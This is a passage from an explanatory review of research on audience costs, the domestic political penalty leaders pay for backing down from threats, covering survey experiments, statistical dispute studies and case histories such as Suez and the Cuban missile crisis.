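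That condition may not hold, for two reasons that Levy and colleagues suggest. Respondents were 8 points more likely to assume that the president had learned something new when he backed in than when he backed out, even though the story mentioned no new information. They may also have taken "stay out" to mean "stay out for now", so that a later intervention hardly counted as breaking a promise. Either explanation would mean that people saw less inconsistency in backing in, so belligerence would explain less of the gap.

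The finding about backing in is also less secure than the one about backing out. *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?* (2022) reports a repeat of the experiment in July and August 2021. Backing out of a threat again reduced support for the president, but respondents supported a president who backed into a war no less than one who had acted consistently. If backing in really carries no penalty, then by the arithmetic above, inconsistency and belligerence each account for half the penalty for an empty threat.

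The balance may also depend on the kind of threat. *Trade Rage* describes an experiment in which a president facing a trade deficit does nothing, threatens tariffs and backs down, or threatens tariffs and imposes them. Americans thought less of a president for making the tariff threat, but they generally supported backing down from it.

### A third suspect: incompetence

The answers to other questions that Levy and colleagues asked suggest another motive. Both kinds of broken commitment made respondents more than 30 percentage points more likely to say that other countries would doubt America's word. Backing out of a threat also raised the share who called the president incompetent by more than 30 points, while entering a war after promising to stay out raised it by only 8. Respondents punished the president more for backing out, the case in which they saw a loss of both credibility and competence.

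Nomikos and Sambanis (2019), in *What is the mechanism underlying audience costs?*, argue that most of the penalty for backing down comes from incompetence costs, the approval a leader loses by failing to achieve the outcome the audience wanted. In a post about the study, *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don't Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy*, Nomikos (2019) reports that these costs lower approval by 28 per cent, much more than inconsistency does.

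Nomikos and Sambanis criticize earlier experiments for using vignettes that leave too much to the imagination. A respondent who reads that the president backed down may wonder whether he discovered that the enemy was stronger than he thought or lost his nerve. One who reads that he stayed out will wonder about other things. The two groups then differ in what they believe about the war's prospects as well as in what they have read about the threat. Nomikos and Sambanis therefore told respondents whether the president's Pentagon advisers expected an intervention to succeed. When the advisers expected success, people thought less of a president who stayed out, and the extra penalty for having made a threat first was smaller.

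They also ran a version in which the leader who backed down was foreign. If Americans punish retreat to protect their own country's reputation, they should not penalize a foreign leader for it, but they still did. Nomikos concludes that Americans disapprove of leaders of any nationality who back down, and that survey respondents dislike inconsistent politicians in general.

This is good evidence against the view that people are mainly guarding the national reputation, but it is weaker evidence against audience costs. A leader deciding whether to retreat cares how much support he will lose, and it matters little to him whether voters will think him dishonest or foolish. If he looks foolish because of the threat, the lost support is part of the audience cost, as it is in Alastair Smith's model. The objection is stronger where people are unhappy about the outcome itself. They would have been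 unhappy about it without any threat, and if a vignette leads respondents in different conditions to believe different things about the outcome, the experiment can mistakenly count that unhappiness as an audience cost.

Knowing why voters punish a leader for backing down helps predict when they will do it. Nomikos points out that most Americans did not want a war with North Korea or Iran. If voters judge a president by whether he gets the result they want, he can threaten either country and back down without losing much support, so the threatened government has little reason to believe him. If voters care about consistency for its own sake, he would lose substantial support by abandoning even an unpopular threat.

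### Wording, party and the alternative of war

Because displays of force did not increase the penalty, it was unclear whether a president could control its size before fighting began. Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, found that he can do so through his choice of words. Their first experiment was part of a large national survey in the autumn of 2006 and had 10,400 respondents. In its scenario, a foreign government massed troops on a smaller neighbor's border and invaded a week later, and the president did nothing. His conduct won the approval of 40 per cent of respondents if he had said that the United States would stay out, 25 per cent if he had said that it would "not tolerate" the invasion, and 16 per cent if he had said that the American military would protect the smaller country.

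The penalty was therefore 15 points for a vague threat and 24 for a specific one. A leader who wants to keep his options open can reduce the penalty by avoiding specifics, but it will still be considerable.

Whether a penalty of this size would keep a president from backing down depends on how people would react if he fought instead, which Tomz had not measured. Trager and Vavreck's second experiment, with 2,500 respondents in October 2008, covered every way the crisis could end. It found that 35 per cent approved of a president who stayed out of the crisis, and 24 per cent approved of one who made a specific threat and backed down. If the president carried out his threat, fought for a year, lost more than 4,000 American troops and failed to drive out the invader, 40 per cent approved. If he lost as many troops but won the war, 55 per cent did.

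By these numbers, a president who cared only about approval would be locked in by a specific threat, because he would rather fight a war he was sure to lose than back down. Oddly, the lost war was also slightly more popular than staying out, although the difference was too small to be statistically reliable. Respondents had read that the country had a significant security interest in the region, and they learned of the 4,000 deaths in a single sentence. A year of casualty reports might have made them less approving of the president who fought.

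The president's party affected how people judged a decision to fight or stay out, but not how they judged an empty threat. Among all respondents, 53 per cent disapproved of a Republican president who fought and lost, compared with 34 per cent for a Democrat. Independent voters were much harder on a Democrat who stayed out (65 per cent disapproved) than on a Republican who did so (23 per cent), though that comparison rests on only 47 people. Trager and Vavreck argue that voters know little about a distant crisis and rely on what they know about the parties. Voters infer that peace was sensible when a president from the more hawkish party chooses it, and that war was necessary when a president from the more dovish party chooses it.

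Support from the other party in Congress has a similar effect. In the larger experiment, a Democratic president's approval for staying out rose by 9 points when Republicans endorsed the decision, while a Republican president's rose by only 2 when Democrats did. In the second experiment, when Republicans criticized a Democratic president whatever he did, his approval was 33 per cent if he stayed out and 51 per cent if he fought and lost. That 18-point gap is as large as many estimates of the audience cost, even though no broken promise caused it.

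Evers, Fisher and Schaaf (2019), in *Is There a Trump Effect?*, tested whether voters in a more polarized period would forgive an empty threat from their own side. They ran the experiment during the presidential transition of 2016, using stories about Donald Trump, Barack Obama or an unnamed president. Republicans and Democrats punished Trump equally for making a threat and backing down. Partisans had strong feelings about Trump, yet the result fits Trager and Vavreck's finding that party made no difference to the audience cost.

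### When people accept a change of course

Presidents who back down normally give a reason, but the president in the basic vignette gives none. In *When Backing Down Is the Right Decision*, Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz (2012) had the president make a threat and then withdraw it, saying that he had received new information. According to Levy and colleagues, 39 per cent of respondents approved of this president, compared with 33 per cent for one who never became involved. The 6-point advantage was not statistically significant, but there was no sign of a penalty.

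The effect was stronger in Levy and colleagues' own experiment. When the president explained that new information showed that intervention was against American interests, and that military experts agreed, approval of backing out rose from 29 per cent to 65 per cent, 14 points higher than for a president who had promised to stay out and did so. The same kind of explanation raised approval of backing into a war from 41 per cent to 51 per cent, which was statistically indistinguishable from the 53 per cent for a president who had threatened war and fought it. In a smaller follow-up survey, they tested the new intelligence and the experts' agreement separately. Each reduced the penalty, the intelligence slightly more.

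Part of the 14-point advantage of the president who explained his retreat over the president who stayed out reflects agreement with the policy itself. People who read the explanation learned that experts considered intervention a mistake. Those who read about the president who stayed out were not told this, and some of them may have thought he should have intervened. A fair comparison would give both groups the experts' opinion, so the result does not establish that a leader gains by making a threat and then finding a reason to drop it. Even so, approval of the retreat rose from 29 per cent without an explanation to 65 per cent with one, which shows that most of the people who would have withheld approval from an unexplained retreat would not punish inconsistency in all circumstances.

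Appealing only to the national interest has produced mixed results. Evers and colleagues found that both Trump and Obama could reduce the penalty by saying that backing down was in America's interest, and that even Democrats who doubted Trump's credibility accepted this from him. In an earlier experiment by Trager and Vavreck, the president said that using force was not in the country's interests at that time and that he would apply diplomatic pressure instead, but this made no difference to the penalty. The two experiments differed in wording, period and the use of real names, so it is hard to say which difference mattered. The most effective explanation in these studies offered a new fact and the agreement of experts.

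The story's narrator gives every such explanation, so respondents have no reason to doubt it. In a real dispute, opponents would say that the president had known the facts all along, or that his experts were covering for him. The leader or organization that most needs an excuse may also be the one people are least inclined to believe. The experiments show that people will forgive a change of position when they accept that circumstances have changed, but not how easily a leader can persuade them of it.

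Sarah Croco, Michael Hanmer and Jared McDonald reported in 2021 that more realistic experiments also tend to find a smaller penalty. They distinguished approval of how a leader handled one situation from general approval of the leader. A person may think a president managed a crisis badly but is doing a good job overall, particularly if she already knows a lot about him. An unnamed president in a vignette, however, has no record apart from the crisis.

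### What the other side sees

Historians have questioned whether foreign leaders notice each other's audience costs, and experiments on the threatening country's public cannot answer that question. *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary* (Takei, Moon and Imada, 2026) instead made the respondents' own country the target of the threat.

In October 2025, 1,404 Americans took part in a survey experiment about a fictional dispute, set in 2035, between the United States and "Country A" over an American military base in a neighboring country. In some versions Country A's leader threatened to remove the base by force, and in others he made no threat. The United States said it would keep the base, and Country A did nothing. Respondents then said whether they thought Country A's people approved of their leader.

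Those who had read about the empty threat were 28.6 points less likely to think so. Americans therefore expect a foreign public to punish an empty threat, much as they do themselves. The drop was about the same whether Country A had a democratic leader (27.1 points) or a dictator (30.0 points), and the gap was well within the range of chance. Takei and colleagues had also assigned the country's region at random, to keep respondents from picturing the democracy as European and the dictatorship as Middle Eastern.

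Before they learned how the crisis ended, respondents also judged how likely Country A was to attack if the base stayed. A threat raised the share who thought an attack likely by 21.8 points for a democracy and 23.7 for a dictatorship, again with no significant difference. This does not support Fearon's expectation that democracies would make more believable threats. The result is consistent with Weeks's argument that outsiders can see that many dictators might be punished, but it could also mean that ordinary Americans don't think much about how foreign governments hold power.

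Respondents who had just read about a retreat could work out, when asked, that it would be unpopular, but the study does not show that this expectation affects how governments respond to threats. A government deciding whether to give way would have to think of the penalty unprompted, before any retreat. The rise in expected attacks does not settle the question, because a threat may be alarming for other reasons. A leader who threatens to attack a base is at least considering it, and he also has a reputation abroad to protect. Takei and colleagues did not test whether people who expected a larger domestic penalty also found the threat more believable.

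Their respondents were also members of the public, who do not decide how to answer threats. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, asked British Members of Parliament, as well as two samples of the British public, about a threat. In their scenario, Russia has invaded Estonia and warns NATO countries, including Britain, not to give Estonia certain kinds of military help. When Russia explicitly threatened to use nuclear weapons, respondents thought it was more likely to use them, and were more willing to give in, than when its threat was ambiguous.

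Together with Trager and Vavreck's results, this suggests that specific wording increases the domestic penalty for backing down and makes the threat more convincing abroad. Schwartz and Horowitz did not establish that the first effect causes the second. They also found some evidence, which varied between their samples, that a threat was even more convincing if Russia had handed the decision to launch to an automated system. Such a system would commit a leader to the threat without an audience to punish him for backing down, because he would no longer be able to back down.

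### From disapproval to lost votes, money or office

All of these studies measure the penalty through survey answers. Trager and Vavreck argue that these answers are informative because a president's approval is closely related to his chances of re-election. But the approval ratings that help predict elections are general, reflecting people's views on the economy, the parties and everything else, while the experiments mostly ask about the handling of a single crisis.

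If a president's empty threat makes 16 in every 100 voters come to disapprove of how he handled a crisis, and one in eight of those voters changes their vote because of it, he loses 2 per cent of the vote. That would decide a close election but make little difference in a landslide. The electoral effect depends on the fraction who would change their vote, which can't be measured with a vignette about an imaginary president who has no opponent.

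Vignettes also keep respondents from forgetting the threat. Trager and Vavreck kept a list of the main facts at the top of the screen while respondents gave their opinions. This is sensible in an experiment on how people react to a broken threat, but real voters may have missed the threat when the president made it, or may not remember it two years later at the polls. On the other hand, a rival candidate can remind them every day. Trager and Vavreck's first experiment included a line saying that the opposition had criticized the president. The line did not change the effect of his wording on the penalty, though it was a much weaker reminder than a campaign would be.

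Survey respondents give up nothing by disapproving of a hypothetical president. But a donor who stops giving also gives up whatever good she thought the money was doing, and an official who resigns in protest loses a salary. People who disapprove in a survey might not act on their disapproval if they had to give something up. To say how many would, researchers have to observe what donors, employees and customers do.

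Removing a leader also takes the coordination that Weeks described, which a survey of the public can't detect. Even in a democracy, a president's party colleagues, financial backers and cabinet can punish him for a retreat long before an election, and they may judge it by different standards from the public's. A survey can show that a retreat has given them a grievance to exploit, but whether they exploit it depends on what they would gain from his removal.

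## Statistical studies of international disputes

Studies of leaders who actually backed down understate the average penalty because of the selection problem. Schultz (2001) showed in *Looking for Audience Costs* that these studies also understate any difference between democracies and autocracies.

Suppose a democratic leader and an autocratic leader each face five crises, and the penalty for backing down varies from crisis to crisis. Fighting would mean a loss of 9 for either leader, so each backs down only when the penalty is less than 9.

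| | Penalty for backing down in each crisis | Average of all five | Penalties actually incurred | Average incurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic leader | 4, 8, 12, 16, 20 | 12 | 4, 8 | 6 |
| Autocratic leader | 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 | 6 | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 5 |

The democratic leader's penalties for backing down are on average twice as large as the other leader's, but the historical record would show an average of 6 for him and 5 for the other leader. The record omits his three largest penalties because he fought in those cases instead of backing down.

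A study of real retreats that finds little punishment is therefore only weak evidence against audience costs. But the selection problem doesn't show that the unseen penalties are large, since the record would look much the same if audiences didn't care about leaders backing down.

### Do threats by democracies work better?

Researchers therefore looked at how foreign governments react to threats, which they can do without observing any punishment. If democratic leaders face larger audience costs, as Fearon expected, their threats should be more believable to foreign governments, which should give in to them more often.

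Many of these studies use the Militarized Interstate Disputes data, a list of threats and uses of military force between states since 1816. For each dispute, the data show whether the target responded with a military move of its own. Schultz treated the absence of a response as a sign that the target took the threat seriously. Democracies have an advantage by this measure. Weeks found that targets resisted them less often than other challengers, both over the whole period and from 1946 to 1999.

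*Audience costs and interstate crises* (Partell and Palmer, 1999) combined data on militarized disputes with data on political institutions and national strength. The results strongly supported Fearon's predictions about which side prevails, except that relative strength also affected the outcome. Weeks's results fit Fearon better on this point, because the challenger's share of military capabilities did not predict whether the target resisted.

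In *Winners or Losers?*, Gelpi and Griesdorf (2001) studied 422 international crises between 1918 and 1994. They found strong evidence that democratic institutions matter because they generate audience costs. They also found support for the claim that democratic leaders choose conflicts they will win, which makes the first finding harder to interpret. A leader who threatens only opponents likely to give in will usually win, even if nobody at home would punish him for bluffing. Researchers can adjust for military strength, but not for what a leader privately knows about an opponent's resolve.

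Schultz offered another explanation for the democratic advantage. Opposition parties want to win office, so they decide whether to support a government's threat based on how they expect the crisis to turn out. Their support gives the foreign government more reason to think the threat is genuine. Democracies could therefore make more believable threats even if voters never punished empty ones.

### Differences among autocracies

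Weeks suspected that the democratic advantage appeared only because earlier studies had treated all autocracies alike. She separated them using a classification by the political scientist Barbara Geddes, whose criteria include whether the leader personally controls the security forces and whether officials owe their posts to him. A regime that meets both criteria is likely to count as personalist. Officials in single-party and military regimes are usually more independent.

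She then estimated how likely a target was to resist each kind of challenger in a typical dispute over policy, adjusting for military power, distance, alliances and other factors.

| Government making the challenge | Estimated chance that the target resists |
|---|---|
| Stable democracy | about 27% |
| Single-party regime | about 27% |
| Military regime | about 37% |
| New democracy | 44% |
| Personalist regime | 48% |

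Threats from single-party governments met no more resistance than threats from stable democracies. Schultz's account of opposition parties does not easily explain this, because single-party governments usually ban such parties. Threats from new democracies met more resistance, as Weeks had predicted.

The estimates are less precise than the table suggests. The gap between military regimes and democracies could be due to chance, but the data don't show that the two are equally believable.

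Personalist dictators may also meet more resistance because they have more to lose from war, for example if they need their troops at home to suppress opposition. Weeks replies that such leaders are less sensitive to casualties, and that a war abroad may keep the army from plotting a coup. Her argument makes the rival explanation less likely, but the data on resistance cannot rule it out.

### Disputes in which nobody made a threat

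Downes and Sechser (2012), in *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility*, raised a more basic problem. They examined the cases in the two most widely used datasets, Militarized Interstate Disputes and International Crisis Behavior, and found few successful threats by democracies. Most of the cases were small skirmishes, border or airspace violations, incidents involving fishing boats and similar events in which nobody demanded anything, according to passages of the article reproduced by the Washington Monthly.

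Suppose a democracy's coastguard seizes a foreign trawler, and the trawler's government protests but sends no warships. A study that counts the lack of a military response as a success would treat this as a threat that worked, although the democracy made no threat.

The datasets also do not separate victories won by threats from victories won by force. A country that demands a province, is refused and then conquers it has won the crisis even though its threat failed.

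Downes and Sechser repeated the test with a new collection of more than 200 compellent threats made between 1918 and 2001. A compellent threat is a demand that another state change its behavior, backed by a threat of force. They found no evidence that democracies' threats are more effective.

Their criticism also applies to Weeks, who used the Militarized Interstate Disputes data. Personalist regimes may meet more resistance partly because they get into different kinds of incidents.

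The new collection has a selection problem of its own, because it includes only threats that governments actually made. A democracy whose threats everyone believes might have disputes with ten neighbors. Six expect a threat and settle beforehand. The democracy threatens the other four, and one gives in. The data would show a success rate of 25 per cent, although seven of the ten neighbors gave way. The result therefore doesn't prove that democracies are no more credible than other states. But the earlier findings in their favor carry little weight, because so many of the cases behind them didn't test a threat.

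### Working backwards from leaders' choices

Another approach, structural estimation, tries to measure even the penalties that leaders avoided. A researcher starts with a game like those in the theoretical literature but treats the size of the audience cost as unknown. For any given size, the game predicts how often leaders will make threats, back down or fight. The researcher then finds the size under which the historical record is most likely.

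In a very simple version, a leader whose opponent stands firm must either fight, at a cost of 6, or back down, at a cost of *a*. Other influences push the decision one way or the other at random. Under a standard assumption about those influences, the leader backs down with a probability of

*1 / (1 + e<sup>a − 6</sup>)*

*a* must be 6 if leaders back down half the time, and about 8.2 if they back down only 10 per cent of the time. Rare retreats are therefore evidence of a large penalty, even though few leaders incur it.

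The method's weakness is that the choices reveal only the difference between the two costs, so an error in the assumed cost of war produces an equal error in the estimated audience cost. If war really costs 4, for example, the same 10 per cent implies an audience cost of 6.2.

Kurizaki and Whang applied the method in *Detecting Audience Costs in International Disputes* (2015). They concluded that leaders of many kinds of regimes face audience costs, that democratic leaders face larger ones, and that the costs can be large enough to make leaders prefer war to concession.

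Kurizaki and Whang (2014) gave more detail in an earlier presentation, *Detecting Audience Costs in International Disputes & Informational Effects of Audience Costs*. The data covered 93 crises between 1919 and 1939, along with about 2,100 cases in which nobody made a challenge. The target conceded in 44 of the crises, both sides stood firm in 37, and the challenger backed down in only 12. They compared a state that makes a challenge and then backs down with one that never makes a challenge, which is the right subtraction for an audience cost. Their estimates can be written as

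*audience cost = 4.09 + 0.41 × democracy score + 0.58 × log of the older state's age*

The democracy score runs from −10 to 10. For the most democratic states, the first two terms add up to 8.2. For the most autocratic, they cancel out, so the estimated penalty comes almost entirely from the state's age or its opponent's. The age term is meant to measure how much a state values the status quo, so it provides little evidence about whether anyone would punish a dictator. The formula also makes the penalty rise steadily with democracy, whereas Weeks's results suggest that it depends on the kind of autocracy.

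The same presentation estimated how much a threat changes the target's beliefs. A threat from the most autocratic possible challenger raised the target's estimate of the chance that the challenger would fight from 40 to 60 per cent. A threat from the most democratic possible challenger raised it from 53 to 85 per cent. The democracy's threat raised the estimate by 12 points more, but the estimate was also 13 points higher for the democracy before any threat. Audience costs are meant to work through the threat, while the initial gap could simply mean that a democracy's intentions are easier to read.

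*Democracy, Information, and Audience Costs* (Kurizaki and Whang, 2016) then compared five versions of the model. The extra effect of a democracy's threat ranged from slightly below zero to 21 points, so the evidence that audience costs improve signalling depends heavily on how the researcher sets up the game.

Another problem is that in many signalling games, the same preferences can lead to more than one stable pattern of behavior, so a record of behavior may not reveal the preferences behind it. In *Estimating signaling games in international relations* (2019), Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco tested the usual methods on the standard crisis-signalling game. The methods frequently failed to recover the correct values, however much data they had. Kurizaki and Whang used a version of this game.

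### More disputes for one country, more peace for all

*Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* (Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco, 2018) estimates a separate audience cost for each country without assuming that it depends on democracy. The data cover 179 pairs of countries monthly from 1993 to 2007. In the model, each country chooses a peaceful action, a crisis-level action such as a threat, or an attack every month. The more hostile of the two choices determines whether the pair begins the next month in peace, crisis or war. A country incurs its audience cost if it reduces its hostility during a dispute while its opponent does not.

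They then calculated what would happen in each pair if one country's audience cost rose slightly. Each pair counts twice, once for each country.

| Predicted effect of raising country A's audience cost | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| A backs down less often | 78% |
| Its opponent, B, backs down more often | 75% |
| A starts more disputes | 81% |
| B starts fewer disputes | 84% |
| The two countries spend more time at peace | 65% |

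In most cases, the model predicts that a larger penalty for backing down makes a leader more likely to start a dispute, because a country that can't easily back down expects its opponent to give way. But the opponent becomes less likely to start one, and this effect is usually stronger. When both countries' audience costs rise together, 80 per cent of pairs become more peaceful.

Israel and Lebanon are partly an exception. In the model, a larger audience cost for Lebanon makes both countries less likely to start a dispute, but the disputes that do begin last three or four months longer on average. The two countries therefore spend less time at peace.

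These percentages are predictions from Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco's estimated model, not observations of countries before and after their audience costs changed. They are the share of pairs that would become more peaceful, and they don't show how much more peaceful those pairs would be.

The estimates suggest that democracy is a poor proxy for audience costs. The two are only weakly correlated (0.18), and North and South Korea have similar estimated audience costs. Among countries that are not strongly autocratic and have a directly elected leader, audience costs averaged 17 in the model's units for those without a foreign rival and 14 for those with one. Voters may give leaders more freedom when the country faces a persistent enemy. Autocracies with legal provisions for removing the leader averaged 12, and those without them averaged 8. This broadly supports Weeks's argument that audience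 costs depend on whether somebody can remove the leader.

However, the model measures something broader than an audience cost. It has no separate term for losing whatever the dispute was about, so the estimated penalty could include that loss. A government that gives up a disputed island would appear to incur an audience cost even if its public did not care what it had said. The penalty could also include damage to the country's reputation abroad. And the model applies the penalty to targets as well as to the countries that started the disputes, although a target may never have made a threat.

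### Public threats and private ones

Comparing democracies with autocracies tests both whether democracies have larger audience costs and whether audience costs make threats more believable. If democracies' threats are no more effective than autocracies', the second claim could still be true, because many autocrats may also fear punishment. If democracies' threats are more effective, the reason could be that democracies choose their opponents carefully or debate policy openly. The regime-type studies give little reason to believe in a general democratic advantage, but they can't establish whether audience costs make threats more believable. The structural studies address the penalty for backing down more directly, but they assume that leaders behave as the model describes.

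A better test of the mechanism would compare public and private threats made by the same government. Azusa Katagiri and Eric Min came close to this in a 2019 statistical analysis of more than 18,000 declassified documents from the Berlin crisis of 1958 to 1963. They compared Soviet statements and actions with the White House's assessments of Soviet resolve. Material actions affected those assessments most, and private statements affected them more than public ones did.

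If audience costs were the main reason for believing a threat, public statements should have had the larger effect. Katagiri and Min suggest that officials struggle to pick out meaningful signals from a mass of public statements, while private messages are more precise. But their study covers only one crisis, and the Soviet Union is an awkward case for comparing public and private threats because the senior party officials who could remove Khrushchev might well have known what he was saying in private.

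## Case histories of international crises

Statistics can show how often leaders stood firm but seldom why. To find out why, a researcher can follow a single crisis day by day through official records, newspapers, legislative debates and opinion polls. Political scientists call this process tracing, and Schultz recommended it in 2001 as a way to detect audience costs that leaders feared but never incurred. Snyder and Borghard used it to study crises since 1945 and concluded that audience costs rarely played a significant role.

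### Choosing crises that favor the theory

They searched a catalogue of crises by the political scientists Michael Brecher and Jonathan Wilkenfeld for democracies that had threatened authoritarian states, then picked the cases that the theory should explain most easily. In some, a leader had issued a clear ultimatum. In others, domestic politics seemed likely to produce audience costs, for instance because officials had privately worried that the public would punish a retreat. If audience costs had little effect even in these cases, they probably have little effect elsewhere.

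| Crisis | Did the target give way? | Did the leader carry out the threat? | What happened at home? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suez, 1956 | No | Briefly, before withdrawing | Little punishment |
| Iran hostages, 1979–81 | No | Only a failed rescue attempt | The president lost support and then the election |
| India and China, 1959–62 | No | Yes | The public backed a hard line |
| Cuban missiles, 1962 | Yes | Only a blockade | Approval rose from 60% to 76% |

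Snyder and Borghard also said they would have been convinced by a public that opposed military action before a threat and then punished the leader for not carrying it out. Such a public would have agreed with the retreat, so it could only be punishing the leader for going back on their word. Snyder and Borghard found no clear case of this.

They had four reasons for expecting this. One was that leaders prefer flexibility to commitment. In a 1977 study comparing twentieth-century crises, Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing found no threat that had committed a previously uncommitted leader. Leaders usually warned of unspecified "grave consequences", and those who issued plain ultimatums had almost always decided to fight already. This is strong evidence against the idea that leaders deliberately use threats to commit themselves. But it fits the other half of Fearon's theory, in which a clear threat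 reveals resolve because only leaders who mean to fight will make one.

They also argue that people care more about what a government does than about whether its actions match what the leader said. People who wanted war before the threat will resent a retreat anyway, and those who did not will be relieved.

They also think that concern for national honor does not depend on threats. Polls from the Iran crisis allow a rough check of this. In early April 1980, shortly before President Jimmy Carter publicly threatened military action to free the American hostages, 71 per cent of Americans agreed that Iran was making the United States look "weak and helpless". In December, long after the threat had failed, 70 per cent agreed.

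Their last objection is that audience costs can make a threat believable only if the target notices them. The target would need to find out what the other country's public thought and conclude that voters would punish a leader specifically for breaking his word. Psychological research suggests that this is difficult, because people tend to see an opponent as more united than it is and to attribute its behavior to character instead of circumstances.

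### A clear ultimatum at Suez

Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, nationalized the Suez Canal in July 1956. Britain and France secretly arranged for Israel to invade Egypt, which gave them a pretext to intervene. On 30 October they told Egypt and Israel to pull back ten miles from the canal within twelve hours, and told Egypt to let British and French troops occupy positions along it. They threatened to use whatever force was necessary if either refused. Nasser refused, so Britain and France bombed Egyptian airfields and landed a small force, but the United States threatened to cut off Britain's access to dollars when the pound was already weak. On 6 November they declared a ceasefire and began to withdraw.

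The ultimatum could hardly have been clearer, so Snyder and Borghard examined what the British public thought before and after it.

| Date of poll, 1956 | Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | Should Britain give Egypt an ultimatum and send troops if it refuses? | 34% | 49% |
| 1–2 November | Is Britain right to take military action? | 37% | 44% |
| December | Was Britain right to accept the ceasefire? | 53% | 34% |

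More people had opposed an ultimatum than supported one, and a majority approved of abandoning the operation. A few days after the ceasefire, 53 per cent said they agreed with how Prime Minister Anthony Eden had handled the situation. Eden resigned in January for health reasons, and his party won a larger majority at the next election. Satisfaction with the French prime minister, Guy Mollet, rose from 29 per cent before the crisis to 39 per cent the following March.

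Snyder and Borghard then examined the complaints of Eden's critics. The opposition Labour Party had attacked the use of force from the start. The fifteen Conservatives who abstained in a vote of confidence in December had wanted a tougher policy all along. Some hawks did object that Britain had stopped too soon, but they were worried about the canal, not the credibility of British threats in general.

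The selection problem affects Suez less than most other retreats, because American pressure left Eden little choice about backing down. But that pressure also gave him an excuse that most leaders who retreat lack.

Steady approval ratings still don't prove that the ultimatum did Eden no political harm. We would have to compare them with his ratings if he had let Nasser keep the canal without issuing an ultimatum, which no poll could measure. It is also unclear which criticism counts as an audience cost. Eden's opponents blamed him for issuing the ultimatum at all, and a speaker in the House of Lords called it a tragic mistake that had split the nation. Snyder and Borghard treat this as a disagreement about policy. In Kertzer and Brutger's terms, some of it is a belligerence cost, which a leader has to consider before making a threat. The polls are much better evidence that Eden escaped a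 large inconsistency cost than that he would have been no better off making no threat.

The British public influenced Nasser, but in the opposite direction to what Fearon's model predicts. According to one of his advisers, he saw film of a mass rally in London's Trafalgar Square against the war and dropped his plan to go into hiding and fight as a guerrilla. He took the British government's dependence on its public as a reason to hold out.

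### Kennedy's regret over Cuba

The Cuban missile crisis seems to fit the theory much better, since President Kennedy made public threats and Khrushchev withdrew his missiles. Snyder and Borghard therefore asked whether audience costs caused the withdrawal.

On 4 September 1962 Kennedy warned that "the gravest issues would arise" if the Soviet Union put offensive missiles in Cuba. On 16 October, meeting with his advisers about missiles that were already there, he said he should have announced the month before that the United States didn't care. He thought doing nothing was now riskier because the United States had said it would not accept the missiles. This comes close to the regret that Fearon proposed as the test for an audience cost.

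But Kennedy didn't say whose reaction he feared. When his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, spoke of "two different audiences" later in the crisis, he meant the Soviets and the NATO allies. McNamara was thinking of Americans when he called the missiles primarily a domestic political problem. He pointed out that Kennedy had promised action in his September warning without saying what kind. Close surveillance, a naval blockade and a further warning might fulfill that promise.

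Snyder and Borghard rely most on the order of events. Before the public knew about the missiles, 70 per cent of Americans already wanted tougher measures against Cuba, though not war. Bundy later said that President Kennedy issued the September warning because of domestic politics. During the crisis, Robert Kennedy told the president that he would have been impeached if he had not acted, and the president agreed. But a public that already wanted tougher measures might have punished inaction even if the president had never issued a warning. Snyder and Borghard conclude that fear of audience costs was real but secondary, and that it arose only because the public was already hawkish.

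Their evidence shows that the two kinds of punishment are hard to separate, but it doesn't show that the audience cost was small. A public that would have punished inaction anyway might still have punished it much more after Kennedy's September warning, and neither the polls nor the recordings of his meetings show how much more.

The evidence about Khrushchev is more damaging to the theory. His foreign minister had told him before the September warning that missiles in Cuba would cause "a political explosion" in the United States, and he went ahead anyway. He consulted no experts on American politics. One of his aides recalled that when Khrushchev publicly demanded that the United States remove its missiles from Turkey in exchange, nobody realized that the publicity would make the deal harder for Kennedy to accept. A leader who paid so little attention to American opinion is unlikely to have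 withdrawn because he thought voters would punish Kennedy for backing down, though the prospect of punishment may have strengthened Kennedy's own resolve.

### Hostages in Iran and a border in the Himalayas

In the other two cases, a leader either suffered politically at home or said that he would. Carter's approval rating rose from 32 to 61 per cent in the weeks after Iranian students seized the American embassy in November 1979. But by March, 60 per cent thought he should have acted more strongly. He threatened military action on 17 April and sent a rescue mission a week later. The mission failed, and he took no further military action. By June, 74 per cent rated his handling of the crisis negatively.

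Snyder and Borghard attribute the fall to perceived weakness and incompetence. In April, 77 per cent of Americans said it had been a big mistake not to give Iran an ultimatum within the first 72 hours, which suggests they wanted Carter to make more threats. A search of American newspapers found no direct complaint that his actions had fallen short of his threats toward Iran. No pollster asked about this gap, so the polls can't show how many people minded it.

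In September 1959, India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, released his government's correspondence with China about their disputed border. The Indian public was outraged at China. The political scientist Richard Ned Lebow argued that Nehru became trapped by the anger he had stirred up, and Nehru reportedly told a colleague that he would lose office if he gave up the disputed territory. In October 1962, after three years of confrontation, China attacked and routed the Indian forces.

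Snyder and Borghard reply that Nehru had favored a hard line throughout. Public interest in the border had died down by late 1960, when he ordered troops forward into the disputed area, so voters were not pushing him. Both he and the public also expected India to win. This is a convincing account of why he escalated, but they are less convincing when they call his remark about losing office disingenuous on the grounds that he dominated Indian politics. Elsewhere, they count the absence of such remarks as evidence against the theory.

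### Ways out of a commitment

Leaders who want to back down have many ways to make it less embarrassing. Snyder and Borghard collected the following, drawing largely on Glenn Snyder and Diesing.

| What the leader does or says | Example |
|---|---|
| Leaves the time, place and means of the response vague | President Dwight Eisenhower's policy of answering aggression at places and by means of America's choosing |
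| Says that the opponent's action was not the kind the threat covered | "Those are not offensive missiles" |
| Says that a concession elsewhere has removed the need to act | Germany accepts part of Cameroon in exchange for Morocco |
| Presents a cheap action as carrying out the threat | Boycotting the opponent's Olympic Games |
| Promises to act later or indirectly | Raising the defense budget |
| Says that the loss is limited, often with the opponent's help | Hitler promises that this is his last demand |
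| Defers to a third party | Eden defers to Eisenhower over Suez |
| Says that a rule, and not pressure, produced the result | The Saar region holds a plebiscite |
| Says that the facts have changed or were wrong | The Reagan administration drops a threat to Nicaragua on learning that the Soviets were not sending it fighter jets |

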